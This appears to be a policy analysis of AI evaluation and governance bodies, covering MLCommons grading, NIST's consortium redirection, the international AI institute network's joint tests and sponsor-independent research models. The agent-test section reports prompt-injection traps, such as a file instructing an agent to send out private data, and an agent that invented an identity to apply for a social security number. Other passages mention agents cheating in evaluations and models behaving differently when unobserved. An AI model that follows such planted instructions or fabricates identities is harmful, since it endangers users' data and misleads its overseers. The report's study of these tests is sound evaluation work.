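Recent projects cover AI-generated media, workers, AI use in large organisations and AI's effects on human relationships. Most produce guidance that companies can choose to follow. For its work on AI-generated media, the Partnership analysed case studies from 18 organisations that support its voluntary framework.

For one project, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 developers report the effects of their models, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They found that the leading companies had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress. Developers had published no research on worker abuse or labour sourcing, and the public still did not know how common most harms were.

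These findings are unwelcome to some of the companies that fund the Partnership. But the summary in Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) divides the companies into "practice leaders" and "the rest of the field" without identifying the companies in each group. Grouping them puts less pressure on any one company than a ranking would. The grouping could be a concession to members, or a sensible way to report evidence that is too patchy for a ranking.

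In July, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy. The public will get access in spring 2027. An independent annual report will assess the records, which matters because organisations have little reason to record their own failures.

The Partnership also created an advisory council in October 2025 to help keep its work independent and rigorous. The 13 initial members were mostly academics but also included employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI company Hugging Face. The Partnership's chief executive chairs the council. The council can give the staff expert advice, but it is not independent of companies or the Partnership's management, since it includes company employees and answers to the chief executive.

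### Grading models by name

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks for AI systems, went further in publishing results about individual developers' models. Its working group on AI safety began in 2023 with participants from universities and from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies whose models might later be tested therefore had a chance to influence the design of the tests.

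The group published a trial version in April 2024. It listed 13 kinds of hazard, had tests for seven of them and did not name the models it tested. The first full version, AILuminate, followed in December with 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate and help with weapons of mass destruction. This time MLCommons published grades for named systems, from "poor" to "excellent".

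Developers have limited room to prepare for the test. MLCommons released about 12,000 practice prompts but kept a similar number secret for official grading, so a company cannot train its model on the official questions. Company employees could still influence the choice of hazards and the standard for each grade before testing began. Most of the grades compare a model with a reference based on openly available models. A model gets a "good" if it gives roughly as many unsafe answers as the reference does, so a lenient reference would make every company's model look safer.

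The list of hazards also concentrates on harmful answers to users and leaves out whether a model deceives its developers or escapes their control. The Frontier Model Forum's workstreams have a similar gap, but this one has a plausible technical explanation. Testers can judge single answers to thousands of prompts far more easily than they can detect a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

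## A government-run consortium: NIST and its members

According to NIST's member list, Partnership on AI and MLCommons also belong to a much larger body, the NIST AI Consortium. Companies and campaign groups work together there too, but a single federal agency makes the final decisions.

The consortium began as a safety project in November 2023, when NIST (2023), following an executive order from President Joe Biden, invited organisations to join what it then called the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Jacob Taylor, an adviser at NIST, said it was open to "all organizations interested in AI safety" that had something to contribute. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium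 opened with about 200 members and grew to about 280. Fewer than half of the letters therefore led to membership.

### What the members signed

The membership agreement of December 2023 set a fee of $1,000 a year, or $280,000 in total from 280 members. One departure would cost NIST less than 0.4% of its fee income, compared with about 17% at the Frontier Model Forum. Losing 100 members would cost NIST only $100,000 a year, and it also has its own budget from Congress. NIST may have dropped the fee since then. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), which summarises the notice that relaunched the consortium, describes joining as free.

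NIST does not depend on the consortium for access to unreleased models either. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists separate memorandums with leading AI developers that give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before and after release. The slides group the consortium agreement with others that supply private benchmarks and data. A developer that leaves the consortium therefore does not withdraw its models from the centre, though it can still use them to bargain.

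The agreement provided for working groups and steering committees, where members could argue for a subject or a method. But it gave NIST's manager "final authority in all decisions". If every member wanted 40% of the consortium's effort to go to severe risks and the manager wanted 10%, the manager could choose 10%. In veto player theory, NIST was the only formal veto player, and the core was whatever NIST preferred at the time. A new manager who wanted 70% could raise the share to 70% at once.

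Participants were to share their results, so each member could benefit from others' work, which gave even a dissatisfied member a reason to stay. Suppose a university laboratory pays the $1,000 fee, spends $20,000 worth of staff time a year on the consortium, and values the results and the contact with NIST at $50,000. If a change of agenda halves that value, the laboratory still gains $4,000 a year by staying.

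A member had to give only 30 days' notice to leave, compared with six months at the Innovative Medicines Initiative. But few of the 280 members could hurt NIST much by leaving.

The clause on amendments matters most for the consortium's later history. It allowed NIST to end the membership of anyone who did not sign an amendment. A contract normally changes only when both sides agree, but although the consortium had 280 separate contracts, no member could block an amendment for the others by refusing to sign.

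The members had no collective veto either, because they had no vote that could bind NIST. The consortium would have lost its value if enough of them had refused to sign, but such a boycott would have been as hard to organise as a joint exit from Partnership on AI. Companies that mattered more to NIST than most, such as leading AI developers, would have had less reason to join a boycott because they could talk to the government directly.

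NIST already used this arrangement outside AI. Under the agreement for another of its consortia, NIST also supplies the manager and offers all participants the same terms. The design probably reflects how a federal laboratory usually works with outsiders, and it caused little controversy while the members and the government wanted similar things.

### How the agenda changed

An appendix to the original agreement described five working groups on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), and safety and security. In December 2024 the members met in person for the first time to review the year's progress and set priorities for 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

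About six weeks later Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and on 23 January 2025 he signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In March WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. In the revision, NIST removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the list of skills it expected from members, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also removed work on authenticating content and labelling synthetic content, and asked one group to develop testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

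*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) described the campaign against "ideological bias" as starting to reach government scientists and their outside partners. NIST had long guarded its reputation as an apolitical scientific agency. That reputation matters in practice because companies can ignore most of NIST's guidance if they do not trust it.

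In June 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that the consortium had supported, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST convene "the NIST AI Consortium", using the new name ten months before NIST announced it. In the March 2026 slides, NIST listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among the resources that would advance "Administration priorities".

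NIST relaunched the consortium on 29 May 2026. In the official notice, NIST (2026) cited Trump's executive order, described the work as "mandated" by the Action Plan, and repeated the plan's call for "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". The statement that members may now make about their participation contains nearly the same phrase. The White House's wording of the new purpose therefore passed to the agency and then to the members with little change.

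NIST had emphasized measurement from the start. In its original FAQs, it promised to build "a measurement science for trustworthy and responsible AI" through "open and transparent" work. By 20 October 2026, NIST had changed the corresponding sentence on its page for new applicants to promise "a measurement science for super intelligence", using the administration's preferred term for AI, and no longer mentioned openness there. On the same page, NIST asks for expertise in security vulnerabilities, explainability and economic analysis, among other fields, but not in safety, fairness, responsible AI or red-teaming, all of which the original agreement had included.

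### The old and new groups compared

Six task groups replaced the five working groups. NIST revived one of the six, on chemical and biological security, from the consortium's earlier years.

| Subject | Before 2025 | Since May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Working group | Task group on gaps and open questions in evaluation methods | Kept, with a different emphasis |
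| Risk management for generative AI | Working group | Task group on tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts | Partly kept |
| Chemical and biological security | Task group | Task group | Restarted |
| Synthetic content | Working group | No group, but authenticating digital content is a possible focus area | Dropped as a group |
| Red-teaming | Working group | No group, though one new group studies susceptibility to attack | Dropped as a group |
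| Safety and security in general | Working group | No group with this general remit | Dropped as a group |
| Early drafts of testing standards | No group | Task group that prepares drafts for private standards bodies | Added |
| Documentation | No group | Task group on templates for describing data, models, systems and tests | Added |
| Language models for intelligence analysis | No group | Task group with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body | Added |

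The consortium still covers some serious safety subjects. Chemical and biological security is among the gravest in AI safety, and the group on risks and impacts could examine many of the harms that concerned the original members. The clearest loss is a place for general safety questions, such as whether a model will follow its developers' intentions. A group on evaluation methods might take up that question, but its description does not require it to.

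NIST also does some of this work without the consortium. Its centre tests models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and measures how easily attackers can hijack AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. It has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations. The work therefore did not disappear, but members who wanted it to continue lost some influence over it.

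The March 2025 revision removed synthetic content, yet the 2026 notice included authenticating digital content among more than a dozen focus areas, according to PolicyRisk. The subject may have returned because the administration found a use for it in court cases. The Action Plan had asked NIST to consider turning its work on deepfakes into guidance for forensic examiners.

Something similar may explain the group with IARPA. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the original consortium was supposed to help organisations apply. But the new group will study misinformation, along with leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. The government still wanted research on misinformation that might mislead its own analysts.

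Several of the additions also look like existing government projects with outside help. NIST was already preparing early drafts of standards on testing and documentation, and the group on risks and impacts supports an evaluation programme that NIST already runs. This may be efficient, since the members join work that has staff and a purpose. But it makes them look more like contributors to NIST's programme than partners who helped design it.

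### Since August 2026

NIST expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. The phrase implies that work had slowed or stopped, though outsiders had few ways to check. When the consortium relaunched, FedScoop wrote that NIST had not made records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments public. NIST now promises members, but not the public, a full list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes.

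Since August, the page for applicants has switched to "super intelligence", and the membership has changed. NIST reported more than 290 participating organisations in March 2026, but its list of 20 October has about 190 names. At least 100 or so of the earlier organisations are missing, and more if any of the listed names are new members.

NIST gives no reason for the difference. Some organisations may have refused the amendment, while others may have merged or lost interest, or their lawyers may still be reviewing it. Some may also be waiting for a corrected copy, because NIST tells members not to sign an amendment that names the wrong lead researcher. Without a list of those who refused, the fall in numbers is weak evidence of a protest.

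Judging by the remaining members, the new terms do not seem to have driven out any one camp. All six companies on the Frontier Model Forum's board are members, as are the safety research groups METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Black in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance are still members, although the government had removed fairness from the expected skills. So are the University of Genoa and an institute at Queen Mary University of London, which had no obvious reason to help promote American technology. These members may have found the remaining work useful enough to accept a purpose they would not have chosen.

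The lack of public criticism from current members reveals little about whether they agree with the consortium's new direction, because NIST restricts what they can say. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" if members go beyond its standard statement about the consortium. On social media, they may reshare posts about the consortium only if the posts came from NIST. An organisation that objects to the new direction can apparently say so freely only if it declines to join or leaves.

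### Why this is redirection

Some of the new task groups have the bland subjects one would expect from compromise, such as templates for documenting data, to which few organisations would object. But the March 2025 revision was specific and divisive. A consortium that included foreign universities and civil rights groups is very unlikely to have settled on America's global position and "ideological bias" through compromise.

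The order of events also fits redirection better than compromise. The members set their priorities in December 2024, a new president took office in January, and the new terms arrived in March. The White House then named the consortium and described its purpose before NIST relaunched it. NIST had the power to impose the change, and there is no record of a vote or a bargain among the members.

A few member companies may have partly shaped the government's preferences. AI developers talk to the White House through many channels, and some may have welcomed less attention to fairness or safety. Such influence would still differ from compromise inside the consortium, because the other members would have had no chance to bargain over the result.

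Part of the change could have a scientific explanation. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure what AI models can do, and better methods would help with almost every safety question. That alone could justify moving effort from red-teaming to measurement. A scientific reason is harder to find for removing the word "safety" from a list of useful skills, or for promoting technology by country of origin.

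### Speed, accountability and the next election

A single decision-maker can act quickly. NIST announced the consortium in November 2023 and says its work began in January 2024. If more than 200 organisations had held vetoes, they might have spent those months negotiating the first working group. NIST's authority also protected the original agenda, since any company with a veto could have blocked a group on red-teaming its products.

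But one decision-maker can also let work lapse, and the members could not restart it. NIST relaunched the consortium ten months after the Action Plan's recommendation, and expected serious work to begin more than two months after that. Any priorities from the December 2024 meeting that depended on the consortium may have waited 20 months.

The argument from accountability is stronger. Voters chose the president who changed the agenda, and they can choose a different one. Nobody elected the companies, universities and charities in the consortium. If these members could overrule a public agency, they would be deciding how the government uses its staff and authority. That power could also have let a few reluctant companies block the safety agenda of 2023, which people who object to the 2025 changes may not have wanted.

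But voters can hold the government accountable only if they can see what it does. They can read the new purpose in an official notice, but they cannot easily find out which projects NIST stopped, what those projects had achieved or how the members responded. The limits on public statements make this harder. NIST could keep all its authority and still publish the task groups' results and let members criticise the programme.

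The single-sponsor model hurts long projects most. Suppose each presidential election has an even chance of changing the party in power, and each change of party redirects the consortium. A one-year project that starts at a random point in a four-year term has a 12.5% chance of being interrupted, and a three-year project has a 37.5% chance. These odds are invented, and chemical and biological security has survived a change of government as a subject. But a researcher who believed the odds would choose a documentation template over a three-year study of whether models behave differently when nobody is watching, even if the study mattered more and no official had discouraged it.

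## The international network of government AI institutes

NIST can change its AI consortium's programme without the members' consent. NIST's AI centre also represents the United States in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but no public document gives any of the network's ten members authority over the others.

### Members and founding terms

The network grew out of the Seoul Statement, which governments signed at an AI summit in May 2024 to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety", according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). In September, the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, joining Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had also signed the statement but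 were not included as individual members.

The institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes them as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". The United States became the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The network's first three subjects were the risks of synthetic content, testing foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), and risk assessments for advanced AI systems.

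Both founding texts are declarations rather than treaties. The network has no common budget, so each government pays for its own institute and decides what its staff work on. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the launch brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content. That is nearly as much as the AI Safety Fund, but it was for one subject rather than the network's general work.

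### How a member can refuse

The members have not published a rule for making joint decisions. They appear to seek general agreement, since their 2026 documents list points of "consensus" and note one question on which "attendees did not reach consensus". But the attendees included people from industry, and outsiders cannot tell whether one government's objection is enough to keep a point off the list.

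A government can refuse most easily by staying away, because it controls its own staff and money. The effect depends on what the other members needed from it. In 2025 the network tested AI safeguards in ten languages. If Kenya had stayed away, the other members would have had to find Kiswahili speakers elsewhere, but losing Singapore, which ran the main tests in every language, would have forced them to rebuild the project.

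The United States did not take part in the next test, which examined AI agents, but the other nine members went ahead. The cybersecurity part still used the US centre's version of a public benchmark. A US refusal might have mattered more if the members had wanted to test unreleased American models, because the US centre has access agreements with leading developers.

### The three joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the network's joint tests. It identifies three tests, none published between July 2025 and October 2026.

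| | Pilot | Language test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for the language tests | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for cybersecurity |
| Tasks | Maths, reading and multilingual ability | About 700 prompts per language on five kinds of harm; separate cybersecurity tests | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking exercises |
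| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Members that ran models | Singapore, UK, US | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK | Australia, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea, UK |
| Other members | Gave input, but the report does not name them | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; US comments on cybersecurity | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

The pilot showed how easily testers can get different results from the same model. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy and the United States 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes compared their code and found that their software read the answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%.

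On a reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining their instructions. If a regulator had assigned each team a different company's model, the difference in testing methods alone could have produced a gap of more than nine points.

For the language test, members translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. More than half the prompts came from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In five languages, including Mandarin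 and Kiswahili, models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

These results came from a single run in each language, and most languages had few human reviewers. The report names the two models but doesn't show which did better, so it puts less pressure on their developers than MLCommons' published grades do.

The agent test gave AI systems simulated tools, such as email and banking software. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send out the user's private data. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other.

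Those rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A few agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One of them invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to treat such simulations responsibly.

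The institutes also used two other AI models to grade the agents. These graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and they were usually too lenient.

In the cybersecurity part, Australia, the EU and the UK varied the settings of two open models, and most changes made little difference. One model often ran out of its budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but doubling the budget barely improved its results. The network's later guidance cites British research in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks, so this finding may not apply to other models.

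### Who controlled the tests

Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. For the agent test, Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and provided the scoring method. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya was well placed to notice errors in a scoring system it did not control.

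Canada's similar role suggests that money does not fully explain this division. Either country may have chosen to specialise, and the reports may leave out some of their work. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part of a test and have direct access to the models. That would give more members a say in the methods, but also give the organisers more people to coordinate. Only three institutes ran the pilot, which took about two months.

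### Guidance in 2026

After the agent test, the network turned to written guidance. Members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025, and the AI Security Institute published the results in February 2026. The eight points of agreement were that evaluators should:

- set clear objectives
- make their methods open and repeatable
- choose settings that suit the purpose of the test
- check the quality of their work
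- report each evaluation separately
- explain the main findings in plain terms
- make results statistically sound and relevant to real use
- consider different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would object to any of these, but the five open questions were more contentious. Members and companies had not settled what to test first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just its model. They also had not settled whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how the tested ability could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, a test can show that an AI model can answer many questions about viruses, but not whether those answers would help someone make a weapon.

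By the time the members met in Seoul in July, three had answered some of these questions in their own papers, the AI Security Institute reported. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help an attacker or spoil a test. France advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision their results should inform. Separate papers let members go further than the common text without needing all the others to endorse them.

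The network also completed its first joint guidance that month. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a 20-page guide for outside organisations that test models with existing benchmarks. It is more specific than the February list. For example, evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model should typically set aside 20–30% of the questions only for the final measurement. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the same questions they report results on. They should also compare AI graders with human reviewers, an important lesson of the joint tests, and look for signs that a model is cheating or has noticed it is being tested.

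The guide leaves out much of what people usually mean by safety testing, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measures of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. It would therefore not cover the main parts of both 2025 tests, on safeguards and agents. NAAIMES explains that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests and that later guidance may cover the other kinds. The members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

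Guidance also gives a reluctant member more influence than a joint test does. A government can skip a test while the others continue, but all ten members presumably have to at least tolerate guidance issued in their name. The move from tests to common documents may therefore have given the least willing member more influence, even if nobody intended it.

### Why the network dropped "safety"

The members confirmed the new name at the San Diego meeting, and the UK became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also linked public trust in AI to adoption, jobs and business opportunities. The news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*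 (2025).

One explanation is that the other members dropped "safety" from the network's name to keep the United States involved. The US removed the word from its own institute's name in June 2025 and stayed out of the agent test. In December, the US centre hosted the meeting that confirmed the network's new name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", among other aims, and that its centre will "advocate for U.S. interests". There is no public evidence that the US demanded the new name or threatened to leave.

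At least four of the ten members, including the US centre, do not have "safety" in their names. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the EU takes part through its AI Office, and France's member is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

A more favourable explanation is that the members chose the technical work they do best. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a long-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable methods. The pilot supports this view because the institutes were already studying methods in 2024 and said they were not trying to produce "safety-oriented results". Their disagreement over simple maths problems also showed why this work was necessary, since two governments that cannot get the same score from the same model will struggle to agree on whether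 it is dangerous.

But the network's subjects changed along with its name. The language and agent tests checked whether models would help with crimes or leak private data, whereas the 2026 guidance covers how to measure abilities in general. The network has continued to test models, one of its three original subjects. The 2026 guidance does not cover synthetic content, the second. Risk assessment, the third, has made little visible progress because members have not agreed on whether to use risk models and their guide does not cover how to interpret results.

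Outside analysts Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members should work towards agreement on companies' safety frameworks. Neither of the network's 2026 documents includes such an agreement or steps towards one. They advise evaluators on how to test a model but don't advise companies on what to do if it fails.

The guide shows American influence. It builds mainly on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks, and NIST noted in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the US centre's efforts. But the guide also draws on Singapore's advice for testing AI applications and on British research, and it uses the term "capability elicitation" instead of NIST's "performance optimisation". Singapore, the UK and the US also led the pilot. The members with the most usable material seem to have had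 the most influence over the text, but this doesn't necessarily mean that one of them dictated it.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The members were interested in measurement before the US government changed, so they did not invent that interest to please the new administration. The narrower joint programme came after the US returned to an active role, so it may have been a concession. Drafts from before the San Diego meeting could show whether members had proposed work on risk and then dropped it.

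The planned guidance on agents will provide more evidence about whether the network has retreated from safety. If the guidance covers how to find out whether agents help criminals or act against their instructions, the 2026 guide will look like a sensible first step. If it covers only how well agents complete their tasks, the case that the network has retreated will be stronger.

Even if the new name was a concession, the other nine governments may have given up little. They keep regular contact with the country where most of the leading developers are based, and each can still run any safety tests it likes at home. The loss would be greater if smaller institutes depend on the network for their programme, because they cannot easily do the work it has dropped on their own.

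### China and other outsiders

China attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but is not a member of the network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence". The network's membership has not changed since its launch.

Admitting China would improve the network's coverage less than one might expect. The existing members can already test Chinese models that anyone can download, and they included Mandarin in both 2025 tests. They lack access to unreleased Chinese models, and they don't know how Chinese institutes test them or what has gone wrong. China's membership would not guarantee any of this, since no member has to share such information.

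The effect of China's participation on agreement would depend on the subject. China could probably accept most of the eight points from February, and requiring its consent to those would add no new constraint. Agreeing on tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons would be harder, because a detailed test can help someone develop the ability it measures. The current members, most of them close allies, have not settled how much to disclose even among themselves, and they might share less if China took part.

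If China were admitted, the network could also lose its American member. The US centre takes part to "counter authoritarian influence", so it would be unlikely to welcome China and might leave or send fewer staff. The network would then lose some of its contact with the American AI industry while learning more about China's.

Repeating the pilot would avoid much of this difficulty. Chinese and American institutes could run the same public benchmarks on the same downloadable model and compare results without exchanging secrets or both belonging to the network. They would learn whether they can reproduce each other's measurements, an ability they would need before either could rely on the other's tests in a future agreement.

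No Indian institute belongs to the network, although the network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026 and its agent test included Hindi and Telugu. These were two of the three languages in which the AI graders made the most mistakes. An Indian member could help correct those mistakes. Unlike admitting China, admitting India would not conflict with the US centre's stated aims.

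## Separating funders from research decisions

The governments in the institute network pay for the work, staff it and approve what appears in their name. Under a firewall, sponsors still pay, but other people choose, review and publish the research. The US National Science Foundation set up a partial firewall for its programme with Amazon. A fuller firewall has four parts.

| Part | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves open |
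|---|---|---|
| Balanced funding from opposing interests | One side paying for the answers it wants | Pressure to avoid subjects that both sides dislike; either side's threat to leave |
| Board without sponsors' employees | Sponsors' votes and instructions | Sponsors' say in who joins the board |
| Separate committees for choosing and reviewing studies | Choice of friendly researchers; reviewers who defend studies they picked | Wording of the call for proposals |
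| Publication whatever the result | Suppression of unwelcome findings | Studies that nobody commissions |

Balanced funding does more to protect a research body's reputation than its income. If a government and an industry each pay half, readers have less reason to suspect that the results favour either, but the body loses half its budget if one of them leaves. Ten sponsors paying a tenth each would make the income safer, but the public might not trust the results if nine of them were companies.

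The publication rule matters because a single study can miss a real effect. Suppose a pollutant is harmful, and each study has a 60% chance of detecting the harm. Of ten studies, about six will find it and four will not. A sponsor who could withhold those six would leave the public with four honestly conducted studies that found no harm.

### The Health Effects Institute

A 1977 amendment to the US Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The companies and their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), did not trust each other's research. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes a period of "dueling, defensive science" that did little to advance understanding. In 1980 the EPA's head and the companies' chief executives launched an alternative, the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit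 that both sides would fund. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired its board for the first 21 years.

The EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree to the directors, but no director may be affiliated with a sponsor. The board then appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how a study gets from an idea to publication:

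1. Sponsors, scientists and others suggest subjects for a five-year plan.
2. The research committee writes a call for proposals, and sponsors may comment on the draft.
3. Outside experts score the applications. The research committee recommends studies from among the best, and the board approves them.
4. The research committee follows the work. Independent auditors check studies that involve people or that regulators are likely to use.
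5. Outside experts and a separate review committee assess the final report. The institute publishes it with the committee's commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

Sponsors take part only in the first two steps. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give the institute a full report of every analysis they ran, so they cannot leave out null results. The institute never recommends policies. According to Greenbaum, the board feared that if the institute took a position, people would read later results as attempts to support that position.

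### Checking the studies behind a regulation

The institute's best-known project was a reanalysis of two earlier studies. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years. A 1995 study used data that the American Cancer Society had collected from a much larger group. Both linked early death to fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The EPA relied on the two studies in 1997 when it set its first limits on these particles.

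Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the findings and wanted the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. A review by either the EPA or the industry would not have convinced the other, so both, along with Congress, called for the institute to conduct one. One expert panel chose and oversaw a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and another panel reviewed the team's work. The team had access to all the data but had to protect the participants' identities.

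It began by checking the records and repeating the original calculations. The results, which the institute published in 2000, were almost the same:

| Study | People in the fine-particle analysis | Extra risk of death in the most polluted city, original | Extra risk, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | About 8,100 in 6 cities | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | About 295,000 in 50 urban areas | 17% | 18% |

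Krewski's team then looked for other explanations, such as differences between cities in income, climate or health care. The link with fine particles held in most of these tests, but the extra risk was concentrated among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide also predicted early death, and the link with particles weakened when the team accounted for it.

Vehicle makers had thus helped to pay for an institute that strengthened the case for regulating them. That alone does not establish independence, because a body controlled by the EPA would have published the same result. But the institute also published a later study whose result suited the vehicle makers. Researchers exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone under controlled conditions and found no clear sign of harm to the heart or circulation.

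The political dispute continued after the reanalysis. In 2013, a US House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind both studies, 13 years after an independent team had examined them.

### Criticisms and recent finances

Sponsors have more influence over the Health Effects Institute than its committee rules suggest. Every five years they decide whether to renew their funding, based on a plan they helped shape. The institute writes that it broadened its scope partly "to respond to sponsor concerns". Responding to those concerns may be a sensible way to stay useful, but sponsors who cannot choose a study can still make a whole subject more or less likely to appear in the plan.

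Honest research can also help a company that profits from delay, because regulators may put off a new emissions limit for years while waiting for better evidence. The institute has a rule against giving policy advice, so it will not tell regulators when they know enough to act.

In an early review requested by Congress, the government's audit office examined the institute's structure, the quality of its research, its cost-effectiveness and its success in reducing disputes (GAO, *Air Quality Standards*, 1986). Much of the recent evidence comes from the institute itself, which counts 38 of its reports among the references in the EPA's latest scientific assessments of four kinds of pollutant. These citations show that the EPA uses the work, but not whether the sponsors' suggestions kept other questions out of the plan.

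The Health Effects Institute's finances have weakened. Its accounts for the year to June 2025 show that EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to the same programme, the EPA's share of their joint funding fell from 45% to 30%. Part of the drop in EPA grants may be due to timing, since one five-year funding period ended that spring.

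EPA contracts for energy research more than doubled over the same period, to $5.1 million, so the agency still supplied 56% of the institute's revenue. But the institute can spend that money only on energy research. It ran a deficit of $2.5 million, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million. Donors had restricted $3.8 million of those assets, which left $2.1 million in unrestricted funds, or less than two months' spending.

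The institute could replace an industry sponsor more easily than the EPA. It lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors. If they supplied all the industry money, each would contribute about 2% of revenue on average, so the institute could survive the loss of one or two. The EPA's share comes from a single agency. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists the agency's Office of Research and Development as a funder, and the EPA has confirmed that it is breaking up that office, according to E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*.

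### The Structural Genomics Consortium

The Structural Genomics Consortium lets its funders help choose individual research targets, which the Health Effects Institute forbids. It began in 2003 with money from the drug company GSK, Canadian public funders and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Merck, Novartis and other companies joined later. Its scientists, originally based in Toronto and Oxford, work out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins. Drug designers use these shapes to find molecules that will bind to a protein and change what it does.

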